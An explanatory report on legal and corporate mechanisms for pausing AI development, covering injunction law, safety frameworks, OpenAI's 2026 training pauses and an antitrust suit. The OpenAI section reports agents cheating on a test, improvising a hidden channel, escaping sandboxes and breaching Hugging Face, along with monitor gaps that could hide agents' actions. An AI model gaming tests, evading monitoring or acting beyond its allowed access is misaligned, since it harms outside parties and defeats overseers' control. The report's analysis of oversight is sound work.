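# Formal mechanisms for pausing or stopping AI development: exit plans, injunctions and suspensions

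## What it means to stop an AI system, and who can order it

Organisations stop building or using AI systems all the time, mostly without a formal process, because the money runs out, the model performs badly or a manager leaves. A stop is formal when a written instrument specifies what has to halt and who may demand it. The instrument can be a company's own safety rules, a contract, a court order, a regulator's decision, a statute or a treaty. Most of the prominent attempts to use such instruments on AI date from 2025 and 2026, and many concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

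*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why AI projects end, distinguishes non-development from abandonment. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed AI system. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system, and it can happen at any point from early data collection to long after launch. It may be voluntary or forced. Chappidi and Singh treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, since an organisation can abandon a useful system as well as a harmful one.

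### Six activities that can stop separately

Most current AI systems are built on a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit a body of data. This process is called training, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer then deploys the finished model by putting it to use for its own staff or for customers.

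Training a model produces a file, so a ban on training does not affect models that already exist. A developer can also shut down a service and keep the model on its disks. "Stopping AI" can therefore mean at least six different things.

| What stops | What can carry on |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting data | Training on data already in hand |
| Training a model | Use and sale of every model already trained |
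| Internal use by the developer's staff | Further training, and customers' use of other models |
| Release of a finished model | Internal use, including use in building the next model |
| A service already running | Internal use, and training of a successor |
| One customer's use | The same service for everybody else |

In the older cases, legal restrictions mostly fell at the bottom of this table. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 public campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Every relevant policy it identified banned the use of a technology rather than its development.

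### Who holds the power, and the three main instruments

The developer controls all six activities and can halt its own work without permission, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August and September 2026. Some developers set rules for this in advance in a safety framework, a published document that specifies which model capabilities require which safeguards and when work must stop. A customer can stop only its own use of the system.

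Outsiders need authority from a law or a contract to stop an AI system. A regulator can act where a statute gives it the power. In one case collected by Johnson and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A plaintiff, which may be a state, can ask a judge for an injunction, as Florida did against OpenAI. Legislatures can prohibit an activity, and governments can bind one another by treaty.

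An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, and a judge can fine or even imprison them. A temporary injunction lasts only until the court decides the case; US federal courts call it a preliminary injunction.

A suspension is a halt that should end once someone shows that stated conditions have been met. An authority can order one, or a developer can adopt one for itself.

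An exit plan is a plan made in advance for ending the use of a system or a supplier, with steps, deadlines and a replacement. It does not stop anything by itself, but it determines how much disruption a stop will cause. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot far more easily than an algorithm on which other processes depended. When US courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, officials scrambled to build a new process, which included training human assessors. The researchers advise owners to create and budget for back-up plans before they need them.

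### The temporary injunction

The injunction has the most settled rules of these instruments. Temporary injunctions matter most for AI because a lawsuit can easily outlast several generations of models, so a final judgment may come too late to stop a training run.

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction in a US federal court must meet four conditions, according to the legal site Justia's page on *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The plaintiff must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money cannot later repair. The balance of hardships between the two sides must favour the plaintiff, and the injunction must be in the public interest.

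In *Winter*, environmental groups objected to the US Navy's use of sonar in exercises off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. One of the district court's restrictions required the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal appeared within 2,200 yards of a vessel. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, calling a preliminary injunction an "extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right". The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that such harm must be likely. It also held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even likely harm to the animals.

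The requirement to show that harm is "likely" is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a court to stop an AI model on safety grounds. A plaintiff who fears a catastrophe would have little trouble showing that money could not repair it, but would also have to show that it is likely, perhaps before the model exists. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale, which would suit such plaintiffs better because a very strong legal claim could make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

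*Winter* holds a further difficulty. The environmental groups' underlying complaint was that the Navy had not prepared an environmental impact statement. The Court saw no basis for halting the exercises while the Navy wrote one, given the credible threat to national security. So a developer's failure to produce a required safety document would not automatically get its training stopped, and a developer with military customers might borrow the Navy's argument. (The Court did add that military interests do not always prevail.)

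Government plaintiffs cannot count on an easier test either. SCOTUSblog reported that in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court majority applied the same four criteria to injunctions under a federal labour statute, even though the statute told courts only to grant the relief they deemed "just and proper".

The best example for AI training is *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to bar Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from using their song lyrics in future training. The request was narrow in that they did not ask Anthropic to retrain existing models or withdraw any from the market. Lee refused in March 2025. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that she found no irreparable harm. The damage to the publishers' reputation seemed to come largely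 from what Claude wrote, and the two sides had already settled that part of the request. The publishers had not shown that training reduced the licence fees they earned from lyric websites, or that damages would be inadequate if it had.

Lee did not decide whether the training was lawful, and the suit continued without the injunction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief in the case seventeen months later.

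Her reasoning on harm raises a problem that extends beyond copyright. Outsiders mostly encounter a model through its outputs, so if a court counts only harm from training itself, a plaintiff can have a strong grievance about the model and still have no grounds for stopping the training.

### Clarity, bond and appeal

The publishers also failed because it was unclear what the order would forbid. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65, in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to the complaint or another document. State courts can have the same requirement, as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* show. The requirement exists because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt, so the person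 under the order has to be able to recognise a breach before committing one.

In *Concord*, the publishers could not say how many songs the requested ban would cover, and the list kept growing. Judge Lee called the request "elusive and poorly defined", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025). An order against training "dangerous" models would presumably meet the same objection unless it defined "dangerous" by a threshold that engineers could measure.

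Rule 65 also limits an order's reach to the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. A rival developer with no part in the case may therefore carry on.

The plaintiff must also post a bond, because a temporary injunction is decided early and may turn out to be wrong. The bond covers the costs and damages of a defendant whom the court should not have restrained. The judge sets the amount, under wording that also appears in the US Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*. The federal government and its agencies are exempt.

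For an AI company, the bond could be enormous. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge barred Comet from Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. Perplexity asked the judge to require a $1 billion bond from Amazon, a figure based on Perplexity's own market valuation. The judge required none, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, because the order affected neither Perplexity's whole investment in Comet nor the company's overall value. That reasoning suits an order about one website, but it would be much weaker if an order halted all of a developer's training.

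Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order on the day it was due to start.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Court orders end only a small share of AI systems. Johnson and colleagues assembled a sample of 40 systems, of which owners or authorities had abandoned 24 in at least one place. The rest were still in use. The researchers divide the campaigns against these systems into six phases: discovery of the system or its harms, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue with the owner, decision, and "death", the period after the system ends. Campaigns often moved back and forth between phases or skipped some.

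In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to stop the system. When a court or an agency forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people on Idaho's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over one benefits algorithm. New laws with a flat ban stopped systems faster than lawsuits under older laws. The sample consists of documented public controversies, so we can learn little from it about systems that were stopped without publicity.

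Chappidi and Singh began with a literature review of what could pause or stop AI development. They screened the first 50 results from each of several academic and general search sources and kept 48 that discussed either informal obstacles, such as public backlash, or "formal mechanisms (e.g., exit plans, injunctions or suspensions)". Following citations added 32 sources, and targeted searches on each emerging theme added another 80.

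From this material they drew six categories of cause: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development lifecycle challenges (such as poor data or weak performance), organisational dynamics, resource constraints, and legal or regulatory concerns. The legal category has seven factors:

- compliance with AI regulation
- data protection rules
- rules specific to a field, such as health care
- a judgment that the system is too high-risk
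- lack of regulatory guidance
- fear of liability
- intellectual property

They then tested the categories on two sets of real cases. The first came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents that held 2,109 entries in October 2025. A keyword search for responses such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" found 143 entries, of which 91 were actual abandonments. The second set came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that the respondents thought should have been. A case can fall under several categories.

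| Cause | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |

The figures are slightly unreliable because the paper's main text gives different database counts for four of the six causes (38 for legal concerns), and its appendix lists legal factors in two survey cases.

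The database and the survey also differ sharply in the stage at which systems were abandoned. In the database, 77 of the 91 abandonments (85%) came after deployment. In the survey, only one of the 12 abandoned systems had reached the deployment stage, and nine ended while the team was still defining the problem, gathering data or evaluating the model. Law may well matter after launch and hardly before, but these figures can't establish that. Chappidi and Singh do not break the legal factors down by stage, so the comparison is between a press-driven list of scandals and a few people's accounts of their own projects. These two sources would probably differ even if stage made no difference.

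More important for the study of formal stops, the paper's taxonomy does not separate legal concerns from legal orders. A company that drops a chatbot because its lawyers worry about data protection can land in the same cell of the table as one that drops a chatbot because an authority orders it to. The paper mentions exit plans, injunctions and suspensions only as a criterion for selecting literature, apart from one remark about injunctions in copyright suits. Its taxonomy classifies the reasons for abandonment and has no category for any of these three instruments.

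Chappidi and Singh add to the gap by excluding systems that were later brought back into use. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe and then continued in Pittsburgh. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of abandonment, but it leaves suspensions that end as planned out of the data.

### Six questions for telling the instruments apart

1. Who decides? The person who wants the stop is often not the one who can order it. Amazon needed a judge, and then the appeals court had a say.
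2. What stops? The answer is one or more of the six activities, for one company or for many.
3. What triggers it? A trigger is the event or finding that sets the mechanism in motion, such as a test result, a breach of law or a lawsuit.
4. For how long? A temporary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and Rite Aid's ban has a fixed term of five years. A suspension lasts until its conditions are met, which may be never.
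5. What enforces it? Behind an injunction stands contempt. Behind a company's own safety framework there may be nothing firmer than the company's management.
6. What allows a restart? A resumption condition states what somebody must show before the stopped activity may begin again. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write such conditions down for systems they abandon. The ones their respondents offered were loose: "more time", in one case, and "better employee bandwidth" in another.

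## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

In August and September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, twice paused part of its model training without being ordered to by a court or regulator. The August pause followed a security breach and a worrying test result, and the September pause followed a second, smaller escape by an AI agent. OpenAI could point to a written rule that called for the August pause, but it relied on its own judgment for the September one, which was broader.

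### The July breach of Hugging Face

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

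OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach mainly to agents cheating on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and shared what they found through a channel they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

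The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on July 19, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. One OpenAI team had seen an early form of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a first security incident on July 5 did not grasp what it meant.

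All of this happened during internal testing, so a rule that restricts only the release of models would not have prevented it. Such a rule would not have improved the safeguards either, because OpenAI protected its internal tests less than its products. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's standard setup can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same test.

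### How a test result becomes a duty to stop

The written rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High must meet a security standard during development and have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

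In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The framework then tells OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

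This resumption condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because OpenAI itself writes the standard it has to specify. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time of the 2025 revision, complained that the sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance OpenAI needs, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

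### The August pause

OpenAI first responded to the July breach by pausing only those research runs of its frontier models in which a model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work job by job and decided what could safely resume.

OpenAI applied the framework on the night of August 6, after recent tests led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July breach. The next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet a new, stricter set of security controls. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it acted more cautiously than the framework's wording requires.

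OpenAI's response was milder than the framework's wording, though. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. The framework's text calls for a halt to further development, but Astra work that met the new controls could continue. The two are consistent if those controls were the standard that OpenAI had to specify, in which case the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. They are also consistent if the duty had not yet arisen, because OpenAI had only failed to rule the threshold out. Neither of OpenAI's two August announcements settles which explanation is correct.

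OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a high score on its tasks, including cheating. OpenAI's investigation found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more common during a training run used to produce the main model in the July breach. The training reinforced this cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques during the test.

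The public learned of the two-week pause only after it had happened. OpenAI's own text describes it in the past tense, and 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, notes that some of the work had already resumed. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), however, presented the pause as a step OpenAI was about to take.

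Other restrictions continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of Astra jobs also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon, according to 刘, and said that the slowdown would affect later releases.

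### What OpenAI added before resuming

OpenAI put stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet, so that a single compromised component would not give an agent a way out. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. For Astra, the monitoring requirement covers every use of the model with tools.

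The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has violated a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if these targets are met, an agent might continue for about an hour after the concern is flagged. In July, eight days passed between the breach of Hugging Face and the alert.

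Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause after an unresolved alert as automatic. According to OpenAI, however, its staff decide whether to pause, and fully automatic shutdown for severe cases is an eventual goal. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run models rather than train them). Because the company is short of chips, this overhead is a reason to expect pressure to relax the rule once public attention fades.

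On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing the model in phases as GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The most serious cybersecurity finding under the framework therefore delayed the model by at most four weeks, counting from the first suspicion.

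### The September halt

On September 20, an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and reached a public chatbot through it, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper. The new monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI rated the episode as less serious than the earlier ones but responded more broadly. It stopped training and evaluating its latest generation of models, and stopped any inference in which those models used tools. The halt applied only to internal research and development. ChatGPT and the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models kept running.

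In this report's terms, OpenAI suspended the other training runs but abandoned the one in which the agent had escaped. It decided not to restart that run and to begin a fresh one with more measures against such behaviour, even though the old run's scoring had already penalised escapes.

An incident triggered this second stop, in September. The framework's halt clause does not explain it, because the clause depends on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical and released it. OpenAI seems to have seen this gap in August, when it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework.

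OpenAI stated its condition for resuming training in one sentence, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press. OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as AI develops. The pause also disrupted OpenAI's commercial releases. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the company had pulled a planned release and that GPT-6.1 would probably be late.

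OpenAI used the pause to test its defences. After July it had cut most of the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for weaknesses in those remaining connections, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked. It plans to keep the block until it considers its safeguards sufficient.

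### When the pauses began and ended

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face breach |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses some Astra work |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
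| September 20 | An agent escapes during training |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces the second pause |
| September 28 | Florida files its request for an injunction |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |
| October 23 | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

The second pause began before Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI, though accounts differ on the order. Condon's report appeared on September 26, two days before the filing. The exact start is less certain. The pause was announced on September 25, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension up to October 1, which puts the start on September 20, the day of the escape. On either date, the lawsuit cannot have caused the pause. Training was still stopped when Florida filed, and it restarted three days later.

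Condon dates the first pause to July, while most reports place it in August. Both dates are defensible, because OpenAI stopped some research runs immediately after the July breach and disclosed the two-week pause in August without giving its start and end dates.

Training had certainly resumed by December. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the date as October 1, based on OpenAI's account. New model releases are weaker evidence, because GPT-6 Astra came out before the second pause began, and OpenAI could have done much of the training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, before that pause too. It is unclear whether the largest reinforcement-learning run went ahead. It was still on hold on August 26, and neither Reuters nor 凤凰网 mentions it in reporting the restart.

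### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a similar promise to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to handle them safely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had toned down that language in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company held in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

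Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. 北京商报 describes the measure as freezing the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and pausing non-essential training. Nolan reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

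Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the company more discretion from its first version, in May 2024. Under that version, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either introduce additional protocols or put further development or deployment on hold.

The strictness of a company's written rule was a poor predictor of whether it would pause training. OpenAI had a halt clause and Anthropic had recently weakened its own, yet both paused part of their training within weeks of each other. Incidents played a part in all three pauses, but only capabilities trigger OpenAI's clause. A framework that also listed incidents as triggers would have fitted the events of 2026 better. It would also have been easier to apply, because it is easier to agree on whether an agent has escaped than on whether a model could attack "many" well-protected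 systems.

### What the law adds to a company's own rules

OpenAI can amend its own framework and is doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan on the day OpenAI announced the August pause. The revision may well make the rules stricter. But if the same leaders can rewrite a rule and decide whether the company has met it, the rule restrains them mainly because they would be embarrassed to be seen breaking it.

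California limits this freedom a little. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By Liu's figures, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 20 minutes of revenue. The act does not authorise anyone to order a halt to training. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also imposes duties tied to published frameworks.

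The weak point is which document these duties apply to. For California's purposes, OpenAI has designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, to be used, among other things, where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

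The two documents define the highest level of cyber capability in almost identical words, but only the *Preparedness Framework* follows the definition with an instruction to halt development. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that a model with unacceptable risk would not be approved, but it is much weaker than an explicit instruction to stop. Its risk procedures also apply to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. California's duty to comply with the published framework therefore probably does not cover the clause under which OpenAI slowed work on Astra.

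SB 53 separately forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that claimed to have stopped training while continuing it might violate that prohibition.

Delaware and California obtained a stronger safeguard in 2025, when OpenAI needed their attorneys general to accept its corporate restructuring. The terms let the Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so this power lies outside the company's management. However, the power covers release, and both escapes happened in training or internal testing. Material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* also go to the committee "for oversight", which does not obviously include a veto. OpenAI's announcements of August 7 and August 18 do not mention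 the committee.

### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Sceptics objected as soon as OpenAI announced the August pause, and 刘 collected their objections from online discussions. People asked what evidence they could check for themselves, because outsiders have almost no way to verify a company's statement that it has finished strengthening its security. Some suspected the pause was marketing. Others worried that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly, since outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

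OpenAI responded by promising a technical report on August 18, and it released one on August 26. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped OpenAI check its understanding of the breach. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that evaluate AI risks, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, another evaluator.

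This is more than most companies disclose after a security failure, but it concerns the breach and the finished model, and would not let an outsider confirm that a training run had stopped or that the conditions for restarting it were met. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified the fixes.

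While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's account of how it spent the pause, but it is not evidence that training had stopped.

The sceptics' best argument is the delay in announcing the restart. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until October 23, so for 22 days anyone relying on its public statements would have believed that its most advanced training was still suspended.

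Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August measures a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Altman also wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, and that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

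## Agreements between developers to slow down, and the antitrust suit against them

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that the plaintiffs accuse the four developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development. They want a court to forbid a joint slowdown, whereas most plaintiffs in disputes over stopping AI want a court to make a developer stop.

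A developer that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in August and September, risks falling behind rivals that continue. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of agreement between competitors.

### What the subscribers allege

*Buist v. Anthropic* is before the federal district court for Northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Their only claim, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, is under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute against agreements in restraint of trade. They ask for treble damages (three times their losses) and an injunction.

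The plaintiffs allege that the companies made the agreement in public. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of AI progress. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

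Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, saying that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

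This may not amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, since rivals often behave alike without one. Praising an essay is not a promise to train more slowly, and the statements the plaintiffs quote set no limit or date. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence because it describes continuing joint work, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest because Lehane did not name it.

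The plaintiffs also rely on a July 2026 statement by senior staff at several of the companies, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories were asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, generally allows competitors to petition the government together, so the statement may help the plaintiffs only as background. The plaintiffs say they do not object to requests for regulation, or to any company slowing down on its own.

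The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

The plaintiffs claim an unusual injury. Subscription prices did not rise, but they argue that subscribers pay for future improvements as well as the current model, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. They concede that the effect has not yet reached any product. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November will not make the loss easier to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show what the companies would have released without the alleged deal.

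By October 3, according to Levine, all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Courts interpret section 1 as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business contracts. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

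Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples. The defendants cannot avoid liability by arguing that the price was fair or that they meant well.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show that the agreement benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

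The choice between the two tests could decide *Buist*. The plaintiffs describe the slowdown as a limit on output and quality, which supports treating it as per se illegal. The companies can respond that courts apply the per se rule only to practices they know well, and that no court has much experience with agreements about the speed of AI research.

Antitrust authorities have, however, challenged agreements to hold back other technologies. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The car makers were holding back something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous.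 A court applying the per se rule would not take that difference into account, even though it matters morally.

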